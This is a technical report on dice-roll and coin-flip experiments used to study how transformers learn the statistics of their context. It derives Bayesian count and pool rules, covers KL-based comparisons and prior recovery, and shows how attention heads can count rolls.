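# Dice-roll experiments for studying how language models track the statistics of their context

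## What a dice-roll experiment is and why researchers use one

A dice-roll experiment tests a language model on a list of rolls of a loaded die. The model receives the rolls so far and gives each face a probability of coming up next. Because the researchers built the source of the rolls, they can calculate the best possible forecast and compare the model's forecast with it. In a small model, they can also search the values it computes along the way for the quantities used to make the forecast. They hope to learn how language models, the systems behind chatbots, pick up the statistics of the preceding text.

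### Prediction, transformers and learning in context

A language model takes a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In ordinary text a token is a word or a piece of a word, but in a dice experiment it is usually one roll, so the vocabulary has six entries. The tokens before the predicted one are its context. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the example "The Earth revolves around the", after which a good model gives "sun" a high probability and unrelated words very low ones. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a penalty over many sequences. The penalty is usually the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

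Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions to the current one as a weighted mix, with weights that depend on the vectors. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received, and this running sum is called the residual stream. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state, and the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's hidden state. For sources as simple as dice, *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) describes a plausible division of labour in which attention selects and accumulates the counts and the feed-forward network learns the map from counts to forecast.

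Training changes a language model's weights. A trained model can also adapt from the context alone, with its weights fixed, which is called in-context learning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) contrasts this with "in-weights learning", which happens during training. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give a well-known example in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. The prompt, the text that a user supplies, consists of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a large model that OpenAI released in 2020, gives its highest probability to "Polish", although nobody trained it specifically to match names to nationalities. Predicting the rolls of a loaded die is a simpler example of in-context learning. The weights stay the same from the first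 roll to the hundredth, but the model's forecast should change considerably because a hundred rolls reveal much about the die.

### One experiment from start to end

The rest of this report refers most often to the biased-dice experiment in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026). A die here is a set of six probabilities that sum to one, and the researchers draw each die so that every possible set is equally likely. One draw might give 0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 for faces one to six. These probabilities are the latent, the unobserved quantity that generates the sequence. The researchers draw a limited pool of dice this way, only three in the simplest version, and use the same pool throughout training.

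To produce a training sequence, researchers pick a die from the pool and roll it 128 times. Once the die is fixed, the rolls are independent. The model receives only the faces, not the die's probabilities or a label identifying it, and must predict each roll from the earlier ones. If the die above lands on two, the loss is about 2.58 bits (log loss in base two) if the model gave that face a probability of 1/6, and about 1.74 bits if it gave 0.30. Over many sequences, these differences in loss push the weights towards a computation that infers the die from the rolls.

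The model is tiny by current standards. It has six layers, each with two attention heads (separate attention operations that run side by side), and hidden states of 128 numbers. Training runs for 30,000 steps of 128 sequences each, for a total of about 3.8 million sequences and nearly half a billion rolls. This takes roughly ten minutes on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

After training, the researchers can record all 768 hidden states the model produces for a sequence, one for each of 128 positions at each of six layers. In the three-dice version, they ran 1,024 new sequences for each die and averaged the hidden states separately by die, layer and position. If the averages for two dice differ at some layer, the hidden states there carry information about which die is rolling. At the last position, the die and the latest face leave at most 2.5 per cent of the variation among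 hidden states unexplained at any layer, so the hidden states there retain very little information about the order in which the earlier faces fell.

A hidden state can contain information that the model doesn't use in its forecast. Yan and colleagues therefore also overwrote the part of the hidden state that encodes the die and checked that the forecast changed as it should. The whole procedure requires researchers to know the true die and the exact forecast for comparison, which is easier with such a simple source.

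### What the simple source buys

For a die, researchers can use probability theory to calculate the correct probability of each of the six faces at every position. These probabilities depend on how often each face has come up and which dice were possible to begin with. Comparing a model's predictions with them is a much finer check than counting right answers. For example, Feder and Urbanke trained one small transformer on coins that land heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time, and another on coins with any bias at all. They tested both on the same flips of 20 and 80 per cent coins. The first model should do better because it has fewer possibilities to rule out, and its total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower. The difference between the two ideal predictors was 2.290 bits, so the researchers could check the size of the first model's advantage, not only that it had one.

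Fresh data are easy to generate, which matters most for distinguishing inference from memory. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) uses the name "Bayesian wind tunnel" for a task with a computable right answer and too many possible sources for a model to memorise. In one such task, each sequence reveals a hidden one-to-one matching of 20 symbols, one pair at a time. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such matchings, and training used 100,000 sequences, so a model cannot predict a new matching well by recalling it. Before the k-th pair, 21 − k equally likely partners remain, which fixes the right degree of uncertainty at every step. Small transformers matched this uncertainty very closely. Networks of similar size without attention missed it by orders of magnitude, which is reassuring about the method because it shows that a model can fail the test.

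Yan and colleagues instead use a limited pool of dice, with new rolls each time. The model can therefore memorise the dice, and the experiment is partly meant to test whether it does. Because the researchers have the list of training dice, they can also test the model on a die that is not on it.

In the dice source, only the die varies from one sequence to the next, so changes of topic or style can't explain a difference between two hidden states. Because the rolls are independent, their order holds no information about the die. The counts of the six faces are therefore a sufficient statistic, which means they contain everything the context reveals about the die's probabilities. This gives researchers a definite quantity to look for inside the model. The tokens also have no meaning of their own. A model trained only on rolls has no earlier associations with the symbol for "four", and swapping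 the six symbols would not change the task.

None of this holds for an English sentence. The word "sun" should clearly be likely after "The Earth revolves around the", but nobody can say whether the right probability is 0.90 or 0.97, or how much should go to "Sun" with a capital letter. According to *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, the prediction depends on grammar, meaning, facts and the dependencies among the words, all of which vary at once from one sentence to another. The sentence, or something very close to it, probably also occurs many times in the training data of any large model, so a good prediction might be plain recall. Agarwal and colleagues make the more general objection that a large model's behaviour on text may look like sound inference, but there is no correct answer to check it against. Dice rolls avoid these problems but resemble language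 very little, and how far the findings carry over to language is a separate and harder question.

### Training a small model or prompting a large one

Researchers train the models described so far from scratch on rolls. In the other common design, they take a model already pretrained on a large body of text and put the rolls or coin flips in its prompt. They keep the weights fixed and observe how the model's forecast changes as the list grows.

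Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, used this approach with coins and several openly available models. They first gave the models 50 variants of prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", read off the probabilities of "heads" and "tails", and rescaled the two to sum to one. Every model gave heads a higher probability than tails before it had received any flips. The words therefore carry associations here, which removes the last of the die's advantages. The researchers also did not choose what the models learned from, so they must estimate each model's starting expectations, its prior, from its behaviour. They still control the evidence, so they can supply flips of a coin with a known bias and test whether the model's forecast changes as probability theory requires, given its prior.

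Training a model from scratch can answer questions that prompting cannot, especially questions about causes. Yan and colleagues varied the number of additional, rarely rolled dice in the training pool from none to 1,024 and retrained the model each time, which let them attribute changes in the model to changes in its training data. The whole series took about two hours of computing, whereas nobody can retrain a commercial language model a dozen times to answer such a question. A small model that matches the ideal forecast shows that a transformer can learn the computation when training rewards nothing else. To find out whether a model pretrained on text has also learned it, researchers have to test that model.

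Prompting also has measurement problems that a purpose-built model avoids. The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, may merge neighbouring flips into one token. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) reports that GPT models' tokeniser often does this to strings such as "01" or "0000" when no comma separates the digits. Some companies also disclose only the few highest probabilities. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) tested a purpose-trained transformer and leading commercial models on the same tasks, in which the model must work out what kind of rule generates the examples. The purpose-trained transformer, with 2.8 million weights, came within 0.01 bits of the ideal uncertainty. The commercial models' uncertainty moved in the right direction, but with an error about 55 times as large. Dalal and colleagues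 call that ratio directional rather than exact, because for the commercial models they had only the top five probabilities or small samples.

In another kind of study, researchers ask a pretrained model to produce random numbers. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tests 11 models on 15 probability distributions and reports that they do this poorly. Producing rolls is a different skill from predicting them, so a model might forecast a given die well and still be poor at imitating it on request.

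### From a hidden source of text to coins and dice

Researchers in this area studied dice-roll prediction before they studied transformers. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses "dice roll prediction" as its first example of learning to predict from experience. It describes training a small recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a memory forward, on runs of ten coin tosses. After training, the network's memory states formed a grid much like the grid of possible heads and tails counts, with the state for heads-then-tails close to the state for tails-then-heads. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to ten prediction tasks, including one with three possible outcomes, and found that the trained agents' forecasts were almost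 indistinguishable from the ideal ones.

Language models came into it through Xie and colleagues, whom a survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits with the first account of in-context learning as Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities over possible explanations as evidence arrives. They suppose that each document has a latent concept. The concept of a short biography, say, makes the text pass from name to nationality to occupation. Given the concept, a hidden Markov model generates the words; this is a source that moves through a series of unobserved states and emits a token at each. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the opening words. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, and the same inference then yields

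$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept}).$$

The forecast is an average over all concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. If more examples concentrate that weight on the right concept, the model performs the right task.

One difficulty is that prompts do not look like documents. In a biography, "German" is followed by an occupation, but in the prompt it is followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", which is a very improbable transition. Xie and colleagues proved that the top-ranked answer still becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that each example contains enough evidence against every rival concept to outweigh the error from these unnatural transitions. When concepts are too similar for that, longer examples still reduce the error.

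The proof assumes a model that fits its training distribution perfectly, which no real network does, so Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial data set built to their specification. Both transformers and recurrent networks trained on this data learned in context, and this ability depended on the latent concepts in the data. Larger models did better in context even when their training loss was the same, which the theory does not explain. However, these experiments measured the accuracy of answers, and a network can give the right answer the highest probability even when its probabilities are far from correct.

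With coins and dice, researchers can check every probability. Coins and dice also reduce the latent concept to one or a few numbers. Markov chains, in which the next token depends on the last one, restore a little of the order that language has. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) explains that the relevant count for a Markov chain is how often each token has followed the current one. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) goes much further and generates every training sequence from a new artificial language, which the model can infer only from the tokens it has already received.

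## The source and the best possible prediction

To calculate the best forecast for the next roll, researchers need to know how probable each die was at the start and how probable the rolls so far are under each die. Both are easy to write down for the dice source.

### Drawing a die and rolling it

Yan and colleagues draw the six face probabilities of each die, $p=(p_1,\dots,p_6)$, from a uniform Dirichlet distribution. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over such lists, and the uniform one doesn't favour fair dice over loaded ones. About 19 per cent of the resulting dice land on one face more than half the time.

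For a given die the rolls are independent, so the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its rolls. If $n_a$ is the number of times face $a$ came up in the first $t$ rolls, collecting equal faces gives

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_t\mid p)=p_1^{n_1}\,p_2^{n_2}\cdots p_6^{n_6}.$$

The right-hand side contains the counts but not the order of the rolls. Suppose 12 rolls produce five ones, three twos, two threes, one four, one five and no six. Those faces can fall in 332,640 different orders, and all of them are equally probable for any given die. The order is therefore no evidence for one die over another, so the counts are a sufficient statistic.

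The rolls are independent only if we know the die's probabilities. If we don't, a run of ones makes a one more likely on the next roll, because it is evidence that the die favours ones. If the rolls were independent even without this knowledge, the context would not help predict the next roll.

### The count rule

Before any rolls, the uniform Dirichlet distribution is the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability of the observed rolls and rescales the result, which gives the posterior, the distribution over dice after the rolls. The Bayesian predictor then averages the probability of face $a$ over all dice, weighted by the posterior. Because the prior density is constant, it cancels:

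$$P(x_{t+1}=a\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\frac{\int p_a\,\prod_b p_b^{\,n_b}\,dp}{\int \prod_b p_b^{\,n_b}\,dp}.$$

The integral in the denominator has a known value, $\prod_b n_b!\,/\,(t+5)!$. The numerator is the same integral with one more roll of face $a$, so its value is $(n_a+1)\prod_b n_b!\,/\,(t+6)!$. Almost everything cancels in the ratio, which leaves

$$P(x_{t+1}=a\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\frac{n_a+1}{t+6}.$$

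This formula, called the count rule below, adds one imaginary roll of each face and then takes frequencies. It gives every face a probability of 1/6 before the first roll. As rolls accumulate, the forecast moves from 1/6 towards the observed frequency. The two have equal weight after six rolls, and the observed frequency has about 95 per cent of the weight after 120. A face that hasn't come up yet still gets a positive probability, which matters under log loss because the penalty would be infinite if a face appeared after a forecast of zero.

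The "plus one" comes from the prior. Yan and colleagues also derive the rule for a more general Dirichlet prior with parameter $\alpha$, which gives a forecast of $(n_a+\alpha)/(t+6\alpha)$. The uniform prior is the case $\alpha=1$. When $\alpha$ is large, most of the source's dice are close to fair, so the same evidence should change the forecast less. With $\alpha=10$, five ones in 12 rolls would raise the probability of a one to only 0.208, compared with 0.333 under the uniform prior.

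### When only a few dice exist

The count rule is optimal if each sequence uses a new die from the full Dirichlet distribution. In the main experiment of Yan and colleagues, however, every training sequence comes from a limited pool. The prior then gives positive probability only to the dice in the pool, and a sum replaces the integral. If die $k$ has prior probability $\pi_k$ and face probabilities $p_{k,1},\dots,p_{k,6}$, its posterior weight and the resulting forecast are

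$$w_k=\frac{\pi_k\prod_b p_{k,b}^{\,n_b}}{\sum_j \pi_j\prod_b p_{j,b}^{\,n_b}},\qquad P(x_{t+1}=a\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\sum_k w_k\,p_{k,a}.$$

We call this the pool rule. We can apply it one roll at a time by multiplying each die's weight by the probability that die gives to the observed face, then rescaling the weights to sum to one. As *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* explains, taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each roll adds its own term to the evidence for each die.

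Suppose the pool contains three equally likely dice. The first is fair, the second lands on face one half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time, and the third is loaded in the same way toward face six. The 12 rolls above, with counts (5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0), have probability $(1/6)^{12}\approx 4.6\times10^{-10}$ under the first die, $0.5^5\times0.1^7\approx 3.1\times10^{-9}$ under the second, and $0.1^{12}=10^{-12}$ under the third. Dividing each probability by the sum of all three gives posterior weights of about 0.128, 0.872 and 0.0003. The best possible prediction therefore gives face one a probability of $0.128/6+0.872\times0.5+0.0003\times0.1\approx0.457$ on the next roll.

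| Face | Count | Observed frequency | Count rule | Pool rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.457 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.109 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.056 | 0.109 |

The count rule gives face one a probability below its observed frequency, and the pool rule gives it a probability above. Three twos and no sixes have come up, so the count rule makes a two four times as likely as a six. The pool rule gives them almost the same probability, because no die in the pool is loaded on two and the rolls have almost ruled out the die loaded on six. The full counts are still sufficient, but with this pool the forecast depends only on the number of ones, the number of sixes and the total, because each die gives faces two to five equal probability.

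Both rules are Bayesian predictors for the same kind of rolls and differ only in their priors. Researchers can therefore tell from a model's outputs alone which prior fits its behaviour better. The difference between the rules fades if the rolls come from the die loaded on one, because both eventually give face one a probability of 0.5, but it persists if the rolls come from a die outside the pool. For example, if the rolls continue in the same proportions up to 120, the count rule gives 0.405 to a one and 0.008 to a six. The pool rule gives 0.500 and 0.100, because it has converged on the best-fitting of its three dice and gives no probability to dice outside the pool.

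Yan and colleagues call prediction by the pool rule task retrieval and prediction by the count rule task learning. When the pool of dice drawn from the Dirichlet distribution is very large, the sum over dice approximates the integral, so the two rules give nearly the same forecasts. It is therefore easiest to tell which rule a trained model follows when the pool is small.

### Measuring the distance between forecasts

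To compare whole forecasts, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true distribution $P$ and a forecast $Q$ it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\log_2\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

This is the average extra log loss from predicting with $Q$ when $P$ is true. It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and positive otherwise. If the three-dice pool in the example describes the source correctly, the count rule's average log loss on the thirteenth roll is 0.127 bits higher than the pool rule's. If the full Dirichlet distribution describes the source correctly, the pool rule's average loss is higher by 0.135 bits. The two numbers differ because KL divergence is not symmetric.

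Yan and colleagues measure the KL divergence between a trained model's forecasts and each rule's, then take the logarithm of the ratio of the two distances. A negative value means the model is closer to the pool rule, and a positive value means it is closer to the count rule. Near zero, the two distances are about equal. The ratio doesn't show how close the model is to either rule, so one also needs the distances themselves.

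Regret compares a predictor with one that has the true die's probabilities from the start. Feder and Urbanke define it at position $t$ as the expected KL divergence from the true next-token probabilities to the predicted ones. Even the Bayesian predictor has positive regret, because it must infer the die's probabilities from the rolls. The amount by which a trained model's regret exceeds the Bayesian predictor's measures how far the model falls short of the best prediction possible without knowing the die.

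The total regret depends heavily on the prior. With $m$ equally likely dice, the pool rule's total regret is at most $\log_2 m$ bits, however long the sequence, because the probability it gives to a whole sequence is the average over the dice and so is at least $1/m$ of the probability under the true die. For three dice the limit is about 1.58 bits. The count rule has no such limit. For a smooth family of sources with $k$ free parameters, Feder and Urbanke give a total regret of about $\tfrac{k}{2}\log_2 t$ plus a constant. A die has five free parameters, because the sixth probability follows from the others, so each doubling of the number of rolls adds about 2.5 bits.

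Over the 12 rolls of the example, the pool rule's losses add up to 29.64 bits and the count rule's to 30.94. Restricting the prior to the three dice therefore lowers the total loss by 1.30 bits for this one sequence.

### Why training favours the Bayesian predictor

The model's training target is the face that came up next, not the posterior. Of all the training sequences from the three-dice source that begin with the same 12 rolls as the example, most come from the die loaded on one, some from the fair die and a very few from the die loaded on six. About 45.7 per cent of these sequences continue with a one, which is the pool rule's forecast. A model that receives these 12 rolls can't tell the sequences apart, so to minimise its average loss on them it must give a one that same probability.

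Feder and Urbanke state this as an identity. For any predictor $Q$ and the Bayesian predictor $Q_B$, with dice drawn from the training prior,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss of }Q]=\mathbb{E}[\text{loss of }Q_B]+\mathbb{E}\big[D(Q_B\,\|\,Q)\big].$$

Training can't reduce the first term on the right. The second term is never negative and is zero only when $Q$ gives the same forecasts as $Q_B$. The Bayesian predictor therefore uniquely minimizes the training loss, even though nobody labels the dice or writes Bayes' rule into the network.

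A unique minimum does not guarantee that training reaches it. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) write that the ideal case requires a network with enough capacity, infinite data and perfect optimisation. Real training falls short on all three. A network may be too small to represent the required function of the context, or the optimiser may not find the right weights even if they exist. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* distinguishes between excess loss that arises because the model's internal representation has lost information about the context and excess loss that arises because the final prediction step uses that information badly. For example, a model of the dice source might fail to keep the counts, or it might keep them accurately but turn them into the wrong probabilities.

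Even a model with more capacity could forecast poorly in very rare contexts. The identity weights each context by how often the source produces it, so a poor forecast in a very rare one adds almost nothing to the loss. The 120 rolls above, with 30 twos and no six, are extremely improbable under all three dice in the pool, so a model could approach the minimum loss and still forecast almost anything after them. The training objective alone therefore doesn't determine how a trained model handles a die from outside its pool, and researchers must test this.

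### How much two coins are worth

Small transformers come very close to the minimum when the source is as simple as a coin. Feder and Urbanke trained one model on the 20 and 80 per cent coins and another on coins with a uniformly distributed bias. Each model has two layers and about 117,000 weights, and was trained on 1.28 million sequences. For the uniform source, the Bayesian predictor is the count rule for two faces, $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$, where $n_1$ is the number of heads in $n$ flips.

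Under the pool rule for the two-coin source, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80 per cent coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. After six heads and four tails, the odds are 16 to 1 and the forecast for heads is 0.765. The count rule gives 0.583 after the same ten flips. A model trained on two coins therefore has to make forecasts much further from 0.5 than a model trained on all coins, at least after only a few flips.

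Knowing that only two biases occur saved the two-coin model 2.293 bits, against an ideal saving of 2.290, a gap well within the standard error of 0.015 bits. This saving is a difference between two models' losses, so it could match the ideal even if both models were wrong by the same amount. But each model also came close to its own ideal. On sequences from its own training source, the two-coin model's total loss over 256 predictions was 0.0017 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's, and the uniform model's was 0.0002 bits lower. Neither gap is clearly different from zero given the sampling error. The average KL divergence from the Bayesian forecast to the model's was around $10^{-5}$ bits per prediction. This is strong evidence that both models learned the right map from context to forecast for their source. It doesn't show how they compute it, and Feder and Urbanke caution that agreement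 in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

### Recovering the prior from a model's own rolls

Aswadi and colleagues recover a prior from the model itself, instead of supplying candidate priors and checking which one fits the model's forecasts. Their method, predictive Monte Carlo, requires only that the model can generate tokens. Starting from an empty context, they sample a token from the model's forecast, append it to the context, and repeat until they have a long sequence, called a rollout. They record how often each token occurred, then start again. The frequencies from many rollouts form a sample from the model's implied prior.

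The method relies on de Finetti's theorem about exchangeable sequences, which are infinite sequences whose probability never changes when their tokens are reordered. De Finetti proved that every exchangeable sequence has the same probabilities as one made by drawing a die at random and then rolling it independently, with the long-run frequencies equal to that die's face probabilities. So if a model's forecasts define an exchangeable sequence, each long rollout in effect draws one die from the prior that the forecasts imply. If the model follows the pool rule for the example's three dice, the frequencies will cluster around three points, with about a third of the rollouts near each. If it follows the count rule, the frequencies will spread evenly over all possible dice.

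Rollouts that start from a non-empty context give the posterior instead. Aswadi and colleagues demonstrate both uses on a transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases. The fractions of ones in the rollouts closely followed the uniform prior when the context was empty. When the context held five ones and 27 zeros, they closely followed the exact posterior, whose mean is 6/34, or about 0.18.

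Aswadi and colleagues argue that comparing forecasts can miss real differences between predictors, because the forecast for the next token depends only on the average of the posterior. Before the first roll, a predictor for fair dice only and a predictor for all possible dice both give each face 1/6, although their priors are very different. This is a good objection to comparing forecasts at one position, but it is weaker when the comparison covers many contexts, because the two predictors disagree after a few rolls of one. The forecasts after every possible context would fully determine the prior of an exactly Bayesian predictor, and rollouts are a practical way to sample from those forecasts.

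A weak point of the method is that it assumes exchangeability, which a trained transformer satisfies only approximately. Each generated token becomes part of the context for the next, so small errors may build up over a long rollout. Short rollouts avoid some of this error but make the recovered prior less precise. After 128 rolls, the frequency of a face with probability 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.027, so two dice that differ by less than that on every face would be hard to tell apart.

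## How a transformer can count rolls

Attention suits the count rule because a weighted average over the rolls can give the frequency of each face. With one extra token at the start of the sequence, a single attention head can compute the count rule exactly.

### One attention head, worked by hand

At each position, an attention head computes a score $s_j$ for every position $j$ up to the current one. An operation called the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the vectors $v_j$, called values, that those positions supply:

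$$A_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j A_j\,v_j.$$

Let the value of each roll be a one-hot vector, with a one for the face that came up and zeros for the other five. If all scores are equal, each of the $t$ rolls gets weight $1/t$, and the output for face $a$ is the observed frequency $n_a/t$. For the 12 rolls with counts (5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0), the output for face one is 5/12.

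Averaging discards the number of rolls. Five ones in 12 rolls and 50 ones in 120 rolls both give an average of 5/12 for a one, although the count rule gives a one a higher probability after the longer sequence. A face that hasn't come up has an average of zero.

Many language models place a fixed start token before every sequence, and this token can supply what is missing. Give it a score of $\ln 6$ and every roll a score of zero. Before the weights are rescaled to sum to one, the start token then has weight 6 and each roll has weight 1. If the start token's value is 1/6 for every face, the output becomes

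$$\frac{6\cdot\tfrac16+n_a}{6+t}=\frac{n_a+1}{t+6}.$$

The start token stands in for the six imaginary rolls. In the example, it receives 6/18 of the attention and each roll receives 1/18, so the output for face one changes from 5/12 to 6/18. The six outputs are 6/18, 4/18, 3/18, 2/18, 2/18 and 1/18, as the count rule requires. Before the first roll, the start token receives all the attention and every face gets probability 1/6. For a Dirichlet prior with parameter $\alpha$, the start token needs $6\alpha$ times the attention of a single roll, instead of 6 times.

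This head is a special case of a circuit that D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) built for Markov chains in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*. Their circuit also gives more weight to positions whose preceding tokens match the current ones. Matching doesn't help predict independent rolls, and setting the strength of matching to zero gives the head described above. The circuit belongs to a simplified transformer without feed-forward networks, and its output is a list of probabilities.

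Attention loses the number of rolls because its weights must sum to one. Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state at each token instead of attending to earlier positions, doesn't have this constraint. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) constructs a Mamba model with the state's decay factor set to one, so that old tokens never fade. This model implements the same kind of rule, with any positive constant in place of the "plus one".

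### From frequencies to probabilities

A standard transformer then computes a number for each possible next token, called a logit, as a linear function of the last hidden state, and applies another softmax to the logits. If the head's six fractions served as logits, the forecast after the 12 rolls would be 0.196 for a one and 0.149 for a six, which is close to a fair die. Multiplying the fractions by a constant would not fix this, because the right ratio between a one and a six requires a factor of about 6.5, while the right ratio between a four and a six requires about 12.5.

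The correct logits are the logarithms of the fractions. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so $\ln(n_a+1)$ also works. In the example, exponentiating these logits gives 6, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives the fractions from the count rule.

The logarithm isn't linear, but the feed-forward network can approximate it. In a common design, each hidden unit's output is zero until its input passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line. A weighted sum of such units is a curve made of straight pieces. With at most 128 rolls, the fractions lie between 1/134 and 1. Eight pieces, each covering a doubling of the fraction, keep the error in the logarithm below 0.06, or about 6 per cent of each probability. Fifteen pieces reduce it to about 0.015. For six faces, eight pieces per face take roughly 50 hidden units, and fifteen take roughly 90.

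The pool rule requires more computation from the feed-forward network. In the three-dice example, each roll of one adds 1.10 to the log odds of the die loaded on one against the fair die, and each roll of another face subtracts 0.51. After 12 rolls the total is 1.92, or odds of 6.8 to 1. Equal attention returns the average, 0.16, so the network has to multiply by the number of rolls before it can compare the dice. It can get this number from the start token. If the start token's value has a seventh entry equal to one, and the rolls have zero there, the head outputs $6/(t+6)$ in that entry. The head's output then determines every count, and a wide enough feed-forward network can approximate any continuous function of the counts, so one layer is in principle enough for the pool rule too.

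In the dice construction, every roll has the same attention weight whatever the die, so the weights are not the posterior over dice. The evidence about the die is in the average of the values. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* examines when attention weights are themselves posterior probabilities, in a setting where the uncertainty is about which source in the context is relevant.

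This construction uses hand-chosen weights, so it proves that suitable weights exist but leaves open whether training finds them. The nearest evidence from trained models comes from Markov chains. D'Angelo and colleagues report that transformers with a start token matched the add-a-constant rule on sources for which that rule is optimal, and that their attention followed the predicted patterns. This makes a similar circuit plausible for dice, although a network could make the same forecasts in other ways.

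The construction shows that one layer can be enough for this source. The dice model of Yan and colleagues has six layers, and its hidden states may well change from each layer to the next, but such changes wouldn't show that the task required six. To show that, someone would have to train shallower models on the same rolls and find that they predict worse. Markov chains are harder because the model must first find where the recent tokens occurred before. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) outlines a way to do this with two attention layers, and its full construction, which relies on normalising the vectors, adds a third.

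### How trained networks count

Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, studied what small networks learn when trained only to count. For every token in a sequence, the network must output how often that token appears, so A, B, D, D, B, B should give 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. Their main experiments used one-layer networks, a vocabulary of 32 symbols and sequences of ten. They varied the embedding size (the length of each token's vector) and the number of hidden units in the feed-forward network from 1 to 128, with five training runs for each combination. They also compared attention with a fixed mixing rule that ignores what the tokens are, and tested networks with and without a softmax or a start token.

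In relation-based counting, one of two strategies identified, attention compares the current token with all the others. The number of matches determines how far the result lies along a single direction, so one hidden unit is enough to read the count. If the model uses a start token and a softmax, the attention weight on the start token can indicate the count, because more matches leave less attention for it. In a hand-built version, for a sequence of ten, this weight is 0.188 if the current symbol occurs once and 0.128 if it occurs five times. One trained network of this type, with only two hidden units, was 99.9 per cent accurate. Its weights differed from the hand-built ones, but its attention to the start token varied with the count in the same way.

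In inventory-based counting, attention only mixes the tokens, and the feed-forward network has a separate hidden unit for each symbol in the vocabulary. The current token, which the residual stream still contains, determines which unit responds, and that unit reads the token's count from the mixture. This strategy needs at least 32 hidden units here.

The network's design determines which of the two methods is possible. With a softmax and no start token, any component that all tokens share has a total weight of one whatever the sequence, so it can't measure a count. Equal attention over dice rolls loses the count for the same reason. Networks with this design came close to full accuracy only when both the embedding size and the number of hidden units exceeded the vocabulary size. Without a softmax, attention can count by comparison even if there is no start token.

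Embedding size matters because 32 symbols can have mutually perpendicular vectors only if those vectors have at least 32 entries. In a smaller space the vectors overlap, so one symbol's occurrences add to another's apparent count. Trained networks with small embeddings did tend to overcount. Some overlap is harmless because the answer is a whole number, so rounding removes small errors. A softmax can also suppress the contribution of symbols that match only partly, and Behrens and colleagues proved that the embedding size then needs to grow only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. They also built a network by hand that counts correctly with embeddings of four numbers. None of their trained networks learned a solution that small, perhaps because it requires extreme numerical precision, so a hand-built network is weak evidence about what training will produce.

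Behrens and colleagues leave open which strategy a network learns when it is large enough for both. In some cases, the feed-forward weights of such networks suggested a mixture of the two.

A dice model with six faces and hidden states of 128 numbers has plenty of room for either method. The task favours something closer to an inventory, because the forecast requires all six counts and comparison with the latest roll gives only one. The results are also hard to carry over directly because the counting networks could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and they had to choose the right whole number. A dice model must get every probability right, so it can tolerate less error from overlapping vectors. Large language models usually have more tokens in their vocabularies than numbers in their hidden states, which makes overlap unavoidable. When Behrens and colleagues asked two openly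 available models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, how often an item appeared in a list of ten, both did poorly, and for some kinds of item they were rarely right about counts above five.

### Why the order of the rolls can affect the forecast

The counting head gives all rolls equal weight, so its output, like the optimal forecast, doesn't depend on their order. If the latest roll had weight 2 instead, the forecast for a one after the example's 12 rolls would be 7/19 (0.368) when the latest roll was a one and 6/19 (0.316) when it was not. Unequal weights that depended only on the face would distort the counts without making order matter. Order matters when a roll's weight depends on its position, or when the latest roll affects the scores given to the others.

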